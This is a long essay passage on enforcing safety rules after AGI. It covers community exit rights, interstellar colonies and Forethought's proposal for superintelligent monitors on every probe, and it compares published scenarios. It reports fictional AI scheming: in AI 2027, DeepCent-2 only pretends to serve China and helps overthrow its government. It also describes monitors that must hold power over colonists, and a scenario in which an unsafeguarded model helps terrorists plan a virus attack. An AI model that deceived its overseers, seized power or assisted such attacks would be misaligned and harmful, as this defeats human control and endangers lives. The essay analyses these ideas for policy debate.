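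AI companies could impose limits of their own. *A red line and oversight framework for government AI* would require a company to run sensitive government uses on its own cloud, where it could monitor and suspend them. For disconnected military systems, the company would supply only models from which it had removed general abilities to profile and target people. A review body of seven senior staff would oversee these limits but report to the company's chief scientist. The ability to switch off a state's security system would also give an unelected company considerable power.

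Public proof that a ruler is spying on his rivals may change nothing if he controls the police and the army. Independent overseers therefore need powers he can't take away, such as holding some of the keys the system needs to run. Human reviewers can provide another check. Replacing those 170,000 reviewers with AI would save money, but it would also remove the people most likely to notice that the system had started looking for dissidents, and to refuse to take part.

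Bostrom also considers building the surveillance system in advance but leaving most of it switched off until an emergency. That would provide protection if a dangerous discovery gave only hours of warning, and most people would keep their privacy in the meantime. He admits that this amounts to "turnkey totalitarianism", because someone could switch the system on for the wrong reason. He replies that a careful project begun in a calm period might forestall a worse one begun in a panic. That is a good reason to design safeguards early, but a weaker reason to install the cameras. Governments could agree in advance on warrants, overseers and an expiry date for emergency powers, and build the narrower systems first, but they would still be unprepared for a weapon that anyone could make at home in an afternoon.

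## Can communities opt out of the settlement without endangering it?

Some people will refuse to live under a monitoring system however carefully it protects privacy, and others will object to the settlement as a whole. Many hopeful visions of the future offer them an exit right, which entitles a person or group to leave a political order and live under other rules. This right protects minorities, lets people try untested ways of life, and makes a very powerful government easier to accept. But if one unmonitored village could start a pandemic that killed billions, everyone outside it would have good reason to withdraw that right.

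### Many communities under one framework

In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick proposed a "framework for utopia", in which any group may found a community on its own principles, as long as nobody has to join it. He could not believe that one society would be best for people as different as Wittgenstein, Elizabeth Taylor and Moses. The communities can be very strict. A commune may insist on equal sharing and refuse to exempt a member who changes his mind, because exemptions could turn it into a different kind of group. In Nozick's view, it may refuse even if every other viable community is also a commune.

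Nozick also argued that the framework would be useful even if one kind of society were best for everybody, because nobody could discover that society just by thinking, any more than cavemen could have. People would have to try many kinds of community, copy the ones that flourished and abandon the rest. He gave a central authority a few jobs, such as stopping communities from invading one another, settling their disputes and enforcing each person's right to leave.

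The political theorist Chandran Kukathas, who bases a free society on freedom of association, pictures it in *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003) as many competing and overlapping jurisdictions rather than a hierarchy. Norton (2021) explains in *Illiberal groups in a liberal society* that minority groups get no special rights under this theory, but they may run themselves illiberally because their members can leave. It is less clear who would stop a dangerous group. Mises Review's *The Inviolable Conscience* (2005) notes that Kukathas sympathises with some forms of anarchism, though he doesn't rule out every role for the state.

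Scott Alexander, who later helped write Plan A, gives the central authority a more detailed job description in *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014), an essay reproduced on the site Slate Star Codex Abridged. A wizard reveals a chain of uninhabited islands and gives a free ship to any group large enough to start a colony. Conservatives found towns where only wholesome films are allowed, and dieters found towns where nobody may leave an open box of doughnuts in the doctors' lounge. The wizard then sets up a united government, UniGov, with five tasks:

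- It prevents wars between communities, using an army that they all pay for.
- It stops communities from harming one another indirectly, for example through carbon emissions.
- It keeps out unwanted media, so nobody may import televisions into a community that rejects modern technology.
- It protects children and guarantees a free ticket out to anyone who wants to leave.
- It taxes people who enjoy a community's expensive schools and then move away to avoid paying for them.

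Alexander expects that the right to leave will restrain oppressors, because a factory that mistreats its workers will lose them to another factory. In his story, the Christians and the capitalists are both patriotic about UniGov because it protects them from pressure to conform.

In this story, people can leave their communities, but no community can secede from UniGov. Nozick likewise wants his framework to stay fixed while the communities within it change. A determined holdout wants to escape the central authority altogether, which neither writer offers.

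### When one exception is enough

Bostrom argues that if biologists discovered how to make a germ that could kill billions in one release, every state would have to prevent its misuse with almost perfect reliability. He says a state that refused, perhaps because its constitution protects privacy, would be "a delinquent member of the international community", and other states would have grounds for complaint. He compares such a state, even one whose government is admirable in every other way, to a failed state that shelters pirates and terrorists.

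An exempt community would also attract plotters. If 8,000 of the world's 8 billion people are plotters, a typical community of 100,000 has about a one-in-ten chance of containing any. But if a hundredth of the plotters moved to the one place where nobody was watching, it would have 80. The community could give them cover even if its founders were entirely peaceful.

Bostrom's argument depends on a weapon that would be catastrophic if used successfully even once, so it is much weaker if the worst a small group can do is wreck part of a city. The argument also requires preventing such attacks, but not by any particular method. Bostrom allows for "whatever other mechanisms are necessary", so a community that could not possibly make such a weapon might meet his standard without camera surveillance.

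The same discovery would undermine Nozick's case for experimenting with many kinds of community. Experimenting works when a bad community hurts mainly its own members, who can then leave. If one experiment can kill everybody, people can't learn from its failure and try another. In Nozick's idealised model, a community affects another only by attracting the other's members, but he acknowledges that real communities affect their neighbours in other ways.

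### What does a community want to leave?

People who say they want to leave a settlement may mean quite different things, and most of them need not alarm the neighbours.

| What the community leaves | What that might look like | Danger to outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| The economy | It grows its own food and takes no share of the wealth AI creates | Small, unless it makes its own chips or DNA |
| The culture | It bans outside media and keeps its own religion and customs | Small, though members may find it hard to leave |
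| AI use | It has no AI assistants, doctors or teachers | Small, though it may miss warnings of an outbreak |
| Inspection | It admits no inspectors and reports nothing | Depends on what its members can build |

A settlement could offer the first three exits generously. They cover most of what minorities have historically wanted, and Bostrom's argument gives no reason to forbid them. He argues for global governance of disputes that could devastate civilisation, and says it need not extend to making states cooperate on other issues.

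Opting out of inspection is different because outsiders can't tell what they are permitting. Consider a farming community of 5,000 people who reject electricity and don't want to be filmed. They pose little danger, and inspectors could confirm this mostly from outside. Sixteen H100 chips and their servers use about 20 kilowatts, roughly as much as 15 to 20 average American homes. To run them day and night, the farmers would need a generator and regular fuel deliveries, or batteries and about 500 square metres of solar panels. Either would be easy to notice in a village without electricity. The ban on imported televisions already requires someone to check what comes in, and the same person could look for chips and laboratory equipment.

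Suppose that the forty-person laboratory buys a remote island and declares that it has left the settlement. Its founders have signed no treaty and threaten nobody. They ask for the same privacy as the farmers, but they are leaving because the settlement forbids the AI they want to build. If twenty laboratories had a legal right to leave for this reason, the one that most underestimated the danger would be the most likely to use it, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse.

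The two communities call for different levels of inspection, which could be set by capability. The farmers could accept a check at the gate and an occasional flight overhead, while a town that wanted its own data centre would have to let inspectors into it. This seems fairer than treating both alike, but communities would have to give up technology to get more privacy, and they would then lose most of their power to resist if the settlement's promise to them were later broken.

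Those who leave may also take dangerous things with them. Nozick asks what a person may take out of a community, and admits that the answer will be complicated. It is more complicated when a whole region leaves. In the discussion of an online critique, *why i think archipelago is the worst post on slate star*, one participant suggests that if California or Texas seceded, it would be a step towards Alexander's archipelago. But the United States assembles its nuclear warheads in Texas. A seceding region would presumably have to surrender its weapons, model weights and large stocks of chips before inspections ended.

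### A short list of prohibitions

The most promising compromise lets communities opt out of everything except a short list of rules. These might forbid attacking other communities, possessing weapons of mass destruction, building AI above an agreed limit, and holding people who want to leave. Each community would decide everything else, from marriage to property.

Nozick's later work suggests a principle for keeping the list short. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy*, he argued in 2001 that a society should compel people only to respect a set of negative rights, or rights against interference, such as the right not to be attacked. This principle clearly forbids releasing a plague, but it is less clear whether it forbids training an AI that has a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone, because doing so would probably harm nobody.

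Alexander describes the same difficulty as a choice between two principles of harm. The strict one lets a government act only against violence and theft. The loose one also covers indirect harms, such as tobacco advertising, and he worries that people could use it to ban almost anything by claiming harm to society. A settlement's list can't be completely strict, since it has to cover dangerous preparations before they hurt anyone. But it could avoid the worst of the loose principle by naming particular acts that could cause mass death, such as enhancing a pathogen, instead of banning "threats to safety" in general.

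Alexander's wizard is well placed to write the rules because he doesn't want to rule the islands. In reality the great powers would probably write them, as the United States and China do in Plan A, and they would be tempted to add rules that protect their own position. Bostrom wants the ability to suppress acts that a very large majority rejects, but he also counts "power-weighted domestic stakeholders", which would give the powerful extra influence over what counts as unacceptable.

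Requiring every community to agree would protect the weak but might block even sensible rules. If 100 communities each had an independent 99 per cent chance of supporting a ban on some new weapon, all would agree only 37 per cent of the time. If 90 votes were enough, the ban would be almost certain to pass. A more disputed rule, which each community had an 80 per cent chance of supporting, would get 90 votes less than 1 per cent of the time. A 90-vote threshold therefore looks much better than unanimity, although it means imposing some rules on communities that voted against them.

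The list of rules can't stay fixed, because nobody knows which discoveries will turn out to be dangerous. Bostrom warns that holdouts can delay an international agreement for decades, and that by the time one reluctant country is ready to join, another may have changed its mind. That would be too slow if a new weapon gave only days of warning, so somebody needs the power to add an emergency rule. The rule could lapse after a few months unless nine-tenths of the communities renewed it.

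Nozick observes that it is fairer to tell someone "don't join" a community than "leave", since a person who has lived somewhere for years has friends and roots there. He suggests that people could join on condition that they are compensated if the community later departs from an agreed structure. Communities could also ask for this protection from a settlement. If the settlement banned a kind of laboratory that a town depended on, it would have to pay the town, which would give the powers a reason not to add rules carelessly.

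A short list of rules can still require a great deal of inspection. In Bostrom's "easy nukes" world, enforcing one rule against making bombs would lead the police to search homes for glass and batteries. Enforcing the AI limit could become similarly intrusive. If better algorithms let someone train a dangerous model on two servers, inspectors who once visited a few giant data centres would have to look in garages, even though the rules hadn't changed.

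Communities could at least have some say in who inspects them. A religious town might accept inspectors from a neutral country, or from another religious town, more readily than agents of a superpower. Inspectors could also agree to ignore anything not on the list. But a community that chose its inspectors freely would be tempted to choose lenient ones, so whoever administers the settlement would need to approve the candidates or occasionally send a second team.

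### People who never agreed

The children of a community's founders can't consent to its rules as their parents can. Nozick thinks children should somehow learn what alternatives exist, and recognises that a strict community may not want its young people to hear about a sexually free one a hundred miles away. Alexander gives UniGov a teacher in every community, and each child takes a class about the other communities and learns where to ask for a ticket out. UniGov also enforces fairly strict laws on child-rearing. Although it is supposed to do very little, it has the considerable power to destroy any town that tries to stop someone from leaving, and it uses that power.

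Even then, exit alone may not protect people. Baccarini and Perhat, in *Living According to Conscience*, share Kukathas's aim of protecting freedom of conscience but argue that his reliance on exit fails to achieve it. Kukathas (2013), in *Exit, freedom and gender*, notes that the scope of the right to exit depends partly on the group, the person's position in it and the society they would enter. After AGI, the gap between the two societies could be enormous. An 18-year-old woman who leaves the farmers might find that everyone her age has had years of AI teaching and medical treatment that she can't make up for missing.

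The settlement also has a consent problem, because nobody born under it agreed to its list of rules. Defenders can reply that people outside a dangerous community never agreed to the risk that community creates. This is a strong argument for rules against mass killing, but it doesn't justify rules about how people should live.

Later generations may not share the founders' dislike of technology. If each generation of farmers had a 5 per cent chance of taking up something forbidden, the chance that at least one did so within eight generations, or about two centuries, would be 34 per cent, so the gate checks would have to continue for as long as the settlement did.

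An individual's right to leave can make everyone safer, however, because people who leave can talk. If each of the forty people on the laboratory's island had a 5 per cent chance of leaving and reporting the project in a given year, there would be an 87 per cent chance that at least one did. But people rarely use exit rights. Alexander points out that Americans constantly threaten to move to Canada, and jokes that one in a thousand does. If the islanders were that unlikely to leave and report the project, as people who had moved there for a cause might well be, the chance of a report would fall to 4 per cent.

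### Freedom from inspection or freedom from risk?

A libertarian can accept the ban on plagues and still reject inspection. Most people who want privacy aren't planning any harm, and searching them because of what they might do treats them as suspects. Libertarians can also argue that a world where no community can opt out is itself dangerous. If people with a bad ideology took over the central authority, independent communities might be the only places where dissidents could organise or show that another way of living works.

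People who prioritize security reply that Nozick's central authority already stops one community from invading another, and should also stop communities from making dangerous pathogens, since a pathogen that crosses a border can do more harm than an army. They argue that punishing the culprits afterwards isn't enough because the pathogen may leave nobody alive to do it. They add that a community could be a refuge from tyranny only if a tyrant couldn't inspect or attack it, and that the same security would protect people making bombs there.

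Libertarians still have a good answer to this: they can demand evidence that a particular inspection is needed. If a village has no chips, no laboratory and no way to get either, the danger of a pathogen doesn't justify reading its letters. Before inspecting a community, the settlement should therefore have to show that the community could do catastrophic harm. As long as weapons of mass destruction require rare equipment, the settlement could seldom show this, and most communities could keep nearly all their privacy.

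If anyone could make such a weapon from household materials, the settlement could show that every community, including the farmers, was able to make one. Prevention would then be unreliable if communities had a right to refuse inspection, whatever was on the list. Alexander's dissenters could still sail to an empty island, but any island on Earth is only a flight away from everyone else, so anyone who wanted both dangerous technology and complete privacy would have to look for them in space.

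## Can a settlement bind colonies in other star systems?

People who want to escape an order that covers the whole Earth can imagine leaving the planet. The investor Peter Thiel has written that outer space offers "a limitless possibility for escape from world politics" (quoted in Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe*, 2026). Nobody has shown that people can settle other stars, but Nick Beckstead, who reviewed the question at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, reports that the best-informed people generally expect it to be possible eventually. He found no book or scientific paper arguing that it is impossible in principle.

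Suppose a settlement lets a group found a colony 100 light years away, and in year 0 the colonists start building a forbidden weapon. No message travels faster than light, so Earth learns of this in year 100. If Earth immediately sends a fleet at 90 per cent of the speed of light, it arrives in year 211. If the colony's industry doubles every ten years, it will by then be about two million times as large as in year 0. Earth could instead stop sending the colony software and scientific discoveries, but the colonists wouldn't notice until year 200.

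Punishment can't prevent the first defection, and the threat of it is a weak deterrent. The colonists have two centuries to prepare, and they may doubt that a government on Earth will still care by then. Kevin Kohler, whom Forethought cites, notes that empires have held together with message delays of up to about three months, the time a nineteenth-century voyage from England to Australia took. Even the nearest star is over four light years away, so a message takes about 17 times as long. Between galaxies, the delay can be millions of years, and Forethought expects that most neighbours of a conquered galaxy would strengthen their own defences and leave the punishment to others.

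### Deudney and Crawford on the Solar System

In *Dark Skies* (2020), the political scientist Daniel Deudney argues that colonies would be dangerous even within the Solar System, and that humanity should not build them once it can. He supports using space for science, asteroid defence and checking compliance with treaties. But he thinks colonies might fight each other or Earth over resources, and that anyone able to move asteroids could use them as weapons of mass destruction. In the distant future, he argues, the colonists' descendants might have so little in common with humanity that they would wipe it out.

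Deudney also fears what colonies would do to government on Earth. A world government with no outside enemies would have little need to build up military power. If other worlds had governments too, each government would have rivals, and fear of them could push even a democratic one towards tyranny.

Crawford (2022), in *Brightening the Skies*, replies that the real danger is anarchy, meaning the lack of any authority above separate states. Humanity already faces that danger on Earth and has to deal with it whether or not anyone leaves. He proposes a federation, whose central government would handle only what its members can't handle alone. Federations can grow, as the United States did when it added 37 states to the original 13. If every colony belonged to an interplanetary federation from its founding, it would not be a foreign threat, and the federation could protect its inhabitants from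 local tyrants.

The American example includes a civil war, but Crawford argues that the thirteen former colonies would probably have fought more wars if they had never united. He also thinks the Solar System is small enough to govern, judging size by how long messages take to arrive. A signal from Earth reaches Mars in at most about 20 minutes and Pluto in about five hours, while a letter from New Hampshire to Georgia in 1787 might have taken weeks.

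This is a good reply to Deudney for colonies as far out as Pluto, but the same comparison of message times counts against a federation between stars. If that letter took three weeks, a message to the colony 100 light years away would take about 1,700 times as long. The American government also kept its union together by sending armies, which reached the rebel states in weeks. A distant colony could formally belong to a federation, but nobody could enforce its membership from Earth.

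### Which disasters does dispersal protect against?

Many people want to settle other worlds so that a disaster on one would leave survivors elsewhere. In the Effective Altruism Forum essay *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, Stone (2025) agrees that this would work for local disasters but argues that others could spread through a whole galaxy.

| Harm | How far it could reach | Does dispersal help? |
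|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war or asteroid impact | One planet | Yes |
| Supernova explosion | Nearby star systems | Yes, once people live further apart |
| Self-replicating weapons | A galaxy, if defences fail | Disputed |
| Vacuum decay | Everything that light from it can reach | No |
| A colony that tortures its inhabitants | That colony | It protects everyone else, but not the victims |

Vacuum decay is the clearest example of a harm that spreads. Some physicists suspect that empty space is not in its most stable state. If something pushed a tiny region into a more stable state, the change would spread at almost the speed of light and destroy all matter in its path. Nobody could see it coming, because light from the event would arrive almost together with the destruction.

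Fleeing would only delay a ship's destruction. If the ship had a head start of 100 light years and fled at 99 per cent of the speed of light, the destruction would catch it after 10,000 years by Earth's clocks. The expansion of the universe will eventually carry some galaxies so far apart that nothing in one can reach another. One participant in the discussion of Stone's essay estimates that this will happen to our group of galaxies in 100 to 150 billion years.

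It is uncertain whether anyone could cause vacuum decay on purpose. Stone gives a 50 per cent chance that it is possible. Lukas Finnveden objects that this figure comes from a survey question about whether vacuum decay could happen at all, and that respondents thought it much less likely that technology could trigger it. Stone answers that sufficiently advanced technology can bring about anything the laws of physics allow. Finnveden rightly counters that physicists can describe a black hole of 10^100 kilograms, but nobody could build one, because the observable universe contains only about 10^53 kilograms. Forethought cites Damon Binder's estimate of about a 25 per cent chance that people could ever trigger vacuum decay deliberately.

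Weapons are different because victims can defend themselves. Stone thinks that attackers would eventually beat any defence, but says that most people he has asked disagree. Finnveden argues that defenders have an advantage because destroying a very distant target requires aiming a lot of energy at a tiny spot, so the target can escape by moving unpredictably. An online essay, *Space settlement and the time of perils*, adds that distant colonies may have little reason to fight. Bolivia and Bhutan, for example, don't go to war, presumably because they hardly interact.

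### Do enough colonies make disaster nearly certain?

Stone argues that if a galaxy-ending act is possible, the chance that some colony eventually commits it is effectively 100 per cent, because even a tiny risk adds up over many colonies and long periods. The philosopher Toby Ord replied with a simple model in which spreading to more planets reduces one risk to civilisation and increases another. Each century, every planet has a 10 per cent chance of destroying only itself and a one-in-a-million chance of destroying all the planets. Survivors can resettle lost planets, so civilisation ends only if every planet destroys itself in the same century or one planet destroys them all.

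| Settled planets | Chance that all fail separately in one century | Chance that one destroys all | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.0001% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 0.0002% | 1% |
| 6 | 0.0001% | 0.0006% | 0.0007% |
| 1,000 | Practically zero | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 1,000,000 | Practically zero | 63% | 63% |

In Ord's example, the first few colonies make civilisation much safer, but after the sixth, each new one adds more danger than it removes. Ord made up the numbers, so six isn't a real target. With 100 billion settled star systems, keeping the total risk below 1 per cent per century would require each system's risk to be below about one in ten trillion.

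Stone's conclusion follows only if somebody can commit such an act. If Binder's 25 per cent is right and vacuum decay is the only harm that spreads this way, the chance of disaster can't exceed 25 per cent, no matter how many colonies there are. But Stone expects other routes, and guesses that he has listed fewer than half of them. He later said that the "probably" in his title meant just over 50 per cent.

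Another commenter, Michael St. Jules, thinks Stone treats the risks as too independent. He gives the example of a coin that might be fair or might have two heads. Each toss that lands heads is evidence that the coin has two heads, and a long period without disaster could likewise be evidence that the disaster is impossible. Stone replies that a civilisation would struggle to distinguish a two-headed coin from one that lands heads 99.9999999 per cent of the time. If 100 billion star systems each tossed the second coin once a century, about 100 would cause a disaster every century.

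The risk also depends on what each colony can do. Ord suggests settlements with no people, ones that use only simple technology, or ones whose inhabitants live in virtual worlds and can't affect anything outside them. He doubts that doubling a star system's population would double the danger, because a well-governed system can restrain its most reckless citizen. The number of independently governed systems matters most.

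### A superintelligent monitor on every probe

Several of Stone's readers answered that AI monitors could travel with the colonists. The research organisation Forethought has since turned this idea into a proposal. The proposal takes the name "nightwatchman" from Robert Nozick's term for a state that only protects people and property and enforces contracts.

Forethought assumes that star systems can defend themselves fairly easily, so that each could live in peace under its own laws. It still sees three ways in which one rogue system could do enormous harm. It could race to grab unclaimed resources, perhaps burning up whole stars to launch faster probes. It could trigger something like vacuum decay, or it could create suffering on a vast scale that nobody outside could stop. Forethought's solution is to require every probe that leaves the Solar System to carry a superintelligence, which would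 govern the new colony in a few respects:

- It would keep enough power to defeat any challenge, and watch for large industrial projects and new superintelligences that might threaten its control.
- It would let a probe leave the colony only if the probe carried a copy of the monitor and obeyed the rules against racing.
- It would prevent prohibited acts, which would probably require checking how people used computing power and other resources.
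- It would accept new rules from legitimate authorities, for example after a vote or the discovery of a new danger.
- It could enforce contracts between star systems if both sides asked it to, and perhaps collect taxes for shared projects.

The contracts matter because cheating is hard to detect from afar. In Forethought's example, Earl on Earth agrees to run computers that produce pleasure, which Andy values, and Andy agrees to run copies of Earl in the Andromeda galaxy. If Andy cheats, Earl finds out two million years later, and he will have kept his own promise all that time. With a monitor in each place, neither would have to trust the other.

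Forethought quotes a brief version of the idea from the space governance supplement of *AI 2040: Plan A*, where the monitor's purpose is to stop colonies from sending probes to seize others' resources. Forethought would also have it prevent catastrophe and mass suffering. Forethought points out that the idea is older than the supplement, since people at the Future of Humanity Institute and elsewhere had been thinking along similar lines for some time. *AI 2040: Plan A* leaves most of the space material out of its main story because, according to *Introducing Plan A*, policymakers in Washington might have found talk of auctioning galaxies too strange.

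Stone had also come close to this design. He listed six requirements for governing a galaxy, including that the system must spread at least as fast as civilisation, that nobody can overthrow or evade it, and that it must know and observe every route to disaster. He remarked that some of these amount to a description of God. Another requirement is that the system should find and work with any alien civilisations, which a rule about probes from Earth can't do.

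### Could anyone check it before launch?

Forethought wants the monitor to be reliable enough that the expected number of failures, across all civilisations and the whole future, is far below one. If 100 billion colonies each ran a monitor for a billion years, an expected total of 0.01 failures would require each monitor to have at most a one in 10^20 chance of failing in any given century. No trial could demonstrate a failure rate that low, so engineers would need a mathematical proof that the software does what its specification says. Forethought hopes that such proofs, together with backups and error correction, will eventually make near-perfect reliability possible.

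The target could be looser, because a failed monitor causes a disaster only if somebody in the colony takes advantage of it. If that happened in only one unguarded colony in a million, a failure rate of one in 10^14 per century would be enough. The looser target still assumes that the monitor's specification is right. *AI 2040*'s supplement says that working out exactly what counts as torture or slavery might take a superintelligence some thought. A proof could show that a monitor followed its specification perfectly, but not that the specification covered everything it should.

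*A nightwatchman on every probe* proposes gaining practical experience inside the Solar System first. People would increase their resources tenfold, see what went wrong, and then increase them tenfold again, with about seven further steps before they controlled all the energy they might want from the Sun. This plan is sensible and would expose many faults, but it can't fully test how a monitor behaves in isolation, because help would never be more than a few hours away by radio.

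Forethought also discusses whether all monitors should have the same design. If they did, a single flaw could affect every colony at once. With ten different designs, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of a serious flaw, there would be almost no chance that all ten were flawed, but a 9.6 per cent chance that at least one was. Variety is therefore better for harms that stay local, because most colonies would still have a working monitor. For vacuum decay, which one rogue colony could trigger, a single design with a 1 per cent chance of a flaw would be safer.

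### Could it stay loyal and in control?

Preventing copying errors is probably the easiest part of keeping a monitor faithful for millions of years, because computers can already detect almost every accidental mismatch between a copy and its original. Keeping its judgement the same is harder. The monitor would have to learn in order to recognise weapons that nobody had thought of when it left Earth and to outthink any superintelligence the colonists build. A proof about the program that left Earth might no longer apply once learning had changed it.

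The monitor starts with a great advantage, since it arrives with the first machines and can control the first factory. But if the colony's industry then doubled every year while the monitor's resources stayed the same, the colony would grow a thousandfold relative to the monitor in ten years, and the monitor would lose its advantage. The monitor must therefore take a share of that growth or control something the colonists can't do without, such as their most advanced chip factories. Either would make it the most powerful institution in the colony, even if it rarely used its power.

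Forethought admits that this conflicts with some ideas of freedom and privacy. It hopes that the monitor would need to watch only large industrial sites, and would apply its strictest surveillance to the worst dangers. Lesser violations, such as a few people evading galactic taxes, would not destroy the universe. But how much the monitor must watch depends on physics. If somebody could trigger vacuum decay with equipment that fits in a garage, the monitor would have to watch spaces that small too.

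Governments could also abuse such a system, and Forethought says nobody should trust a government with it today. Forethought would probably oppose the proposal if engineers couldn't guarantee that the monitor would enforce only the narrow list of rules. That guarantee matters a lot because a monitor that can defeat everybody in a star system could impose any other rules just as easily, and the inhabitants could appeal only to people many light years away.

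### Who could change the rules?

Forethought's first objection to its own plan is that it could lock in bad rules. Rules that were too broad and too hard to change could stop moral progress, while rogues would find a way around rules that were too narrow and rewrite ones that were too easy to change. Forethought wants people to decide the final rules only after long reflection, and argues that alternatives such as filling the universe with a single kind of blissful mind or letting a wise AI make every important decision could be worse.

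Changing the rules later would be very slow. The Milky Way is roughly 100,000 light years across, so if officials at one edge collected votes from the other and sent back the result, it would arrive about 200,000 years after the votes were cast. A warning about a new danger could also arrive too late, because colonists might make the same discovery while the warning was on its way. Forethought expects science to be so advanced before departure that few warnings would be needed, and notes that the most distant colonies will eventually be unable to receive messages. Anyone who could forge an update might also take control of every monitor that accepted it.

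An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?*, recommends that major new institutions expire unless people renew them. Intelsat, an international satellite network, began under temporary agreements. Negotiations for permanent agreements started five years later, and the new agreements came into force four years after that. Renewal would be hard to arrange between star systems. If a colony could decline to renew its monitor, one that wanted to break the rules would decline. If Earth had to renew it instead, a lost message might shut the monitor down.

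Forethought's own time limit is much longer. The monitors could switch themselves off once the expansion of the universe had separated the galaxies for good, since a disaster in one could no longer reach another. Forethought suggests that most of the lives ever lived might come after that point. But nobody would then be left to prevent a colony from torturing its own people.

Whose property the monitors protect also matters. *Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality* objects that *AI 2040*'s ending turns the pre-AGI distribution of wealth into permanent ownership of galaxies, with an underclass that is rich by today's standards but can never catch up. If no one could overthrow the monitors, that distribution would be far harder to undo than any inheritance on Earth. The short list of rules would be easier to defend if it banned only mass killing and mass suffering, though colonists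 might then race for resources.

### What if one probe leaves first?

The proposal does not cover colonies whose founders left before the rule existed. Forethought would tolerate early probes that were slow or unable to reproduce, but thinks sending fast ones and hoping monitors could follow later would be imprudent. Stone would ban interstellar travel until people had worked out how to govern it. He is less worried about a mission in the next few decades, because a faster ship could probably overtake it.

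How late a pursuer can leave and still overtake a probe depends heavily on their speeds. A probe travelling at 10 per cent of the speed of light would take 1,000 years to reach a star 100 light years away. A pursuer at 90 per cent would take 111 years, so it could leave more than eight centuries later and arrive first. But if the first probe travelled at 99 per cent of the speed of light, even a pursuer at 99.9 per cent would have to leave within 11 months. A pursuer that arrived late might find an established colony that was hard to defeat and had already sent out probes of its own.

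Fast launches should also be easier to detect because they take far more energy. Accelerating one kilogram to 99 per cent of the speed of light takes at least as much energy as a one-gigawatt power station produces in 17 years. For 10 per cent of the speed of light, the station needs only about five days. A small group with a remote asteroid base might launch a slow probe unnoticed. Others would then have centuries to overtake it, but wouldn't know it existed.

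## Which imagined futures say how they stop a defector?

Forethought designed its nightwatchman by asking which acts a distant colony must never commit and what could prevent them. Most writers who describe life after AGI start from something else, such as a race between two countries or an end to disease, and some never say what happens to someone who breaks the rules. Four questions help compare these imagined futures: who could still cause a disaster, what stops them, whether the writer describes the enforcement or only implies it, and what ordinary people would notice about it.

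Some writers don't explain how a defector would be stopped because they assume the danger away, for instance by supposing that AI never gets good at designing viruses. Readers can then decide whether they believe that assumption. Others don't mention the danger, so it's unclear whether they had a solution in mind or never thought about it.

### Treaties built for great powers

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, has two endings. In the happier "slowdown" ending, OpenBrain, a fictional American company, gives up an AI it can't trust and builds a series of safer ones. By spring 2028 it has a superintelligence, Safer-4, under a committee of technology executives and government officials. China's best system, DeepCent-2, only pretends to serve China. In July the two AIs negotiate a treaty and agree to design a third AI, Consensus-1, whose overriding purpose is to enforce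 it. Both countries then start replacing their chips with ones that can run only AIs that obey the treaty.

The AIs "need not track down every last chip" for this to work. Once a large majority of the chips in each country serve the treaty, a government would have to win a civil war against its own machines before it could attack the other. This is a clever way to deal with a superpower that cheats, but it doesn't help against someone who needs few chips. If two-thirds of the chips had been replaced, the remaining third could still run any software, and 38 H100s are enough to hold a 3-terabyte model.

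The story includes a weapon such a person might want. In February 2028, testers ask an earlier system, Safer-3, for the most dangerous thing it could do, and it offers plans for a mirror-life organism that would probably destroy the biosphere. The ending never returns to these plans. By 2029 people have a superintelligent adviser on their phones. The only hints about why nobody uses it to make the organism are that the adviser tries to answer honestly "except on certain topics" and that the government has a "superintelligent surveillance system which some would call dystopian". Readers learn that the surveillance system is mostly used to fight real crime, but not what it watches.

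Holdout states disappear from the story in 2030. DeepCent-2 helps overthrow the Chinese government in a bloodless coup, and similar things happen elsewhere. Countries join a world government that the United States obviously controls, and none asks to stay out.

*Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, contains five scenarios with two endings each. In the ending called Multipolar World, a nuclear standoff over Taiwan leads to a truce on military AI. Auditors from third countries monitor the main data centres and chip factories on site, using satellites and tamper-evident cameras as well. Özcan and colleagues ask whether better algorithms could allow dangerous training on "smaller, underground clusters", but they leave the question open.

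This truce is aimed at states, but it also strongly affects ordinary people. Auditors can no longer tell normal use of an AI from secret training, so governments restrict commercial AI severely and markets crash. In another ending, Unstable Pause, the United States and China keep their newest models from the public, partly so that terrorists can't misuse them. Small actors still can't get the models, but in 2031 the two governments start using them in a pilot programme that generals on both sides treat as a sprint.

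*AI 2040: Plan A* describes enforcement in much more detail than any of these, but again most of it is aimed at governments that hide chips. *Introducing Plan A* adds some protection against theft. The data centres' outgoing connections are so slow that copying a model's weights would take decades, and guards search people for USB drives. If copying a 3-terabyte model takes twenty years, the connection runs at about 38 kilobits a second, slower than a late-1990s dial-up modem. That speed is hard to reconcile with AI that everyone in the world can use, unless the models are far larger than today's or the public's copies run somewhere less secure.

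Scott Alexander also admits in the same essay that completely stopping the spread of dangerous AI to cheap hardware might take "authoritarian-seeming interventions". Plan A avoids these by finishing within a decade or two.

### Small actors who get through

The scenario Take-off contains Özcan and colleagues' fullest account of a small actor. In early 2029, a Chinese company publishes the weights of two superintelligent models because it fears American dominance more than misuse. A terrorist group gets a copy without safeguards and asks it to help plan an attack with a virus that mostly harms certain ethnic groups. The model recommends a free biological design tool and writes code in the obscure programming language the tool needs. The group then finds a laboratory that makes DNA without checking its orders, and a trained biologist in the group completes the remaining steps.

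Several barriers fail in this story. The developer had tried to keep dangerous material out of the training data, and most laboratories presumably checked their orders, but the terrorists needed only one that didn't. Intelligence agencies, which also have superintelligent AI, notice the plot late. The terrorists release the virus at an international airport. A few travellers die, but officials there cancel flights just in time, and a strict national lockdown contains the outbreak.

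Afterwards, governments crack down on biological laboratories, resume testing wastewater on a massive scale, speed up vaccine development and require ultraviolet disinfection in public buildings. These measures do address how to stop the next group, and most of them protect people without identifying anyone. But the first group failed partly through luck. If its virus had spread for two weeks before causing symptoms, passengers on earlier flights would have carried it out.

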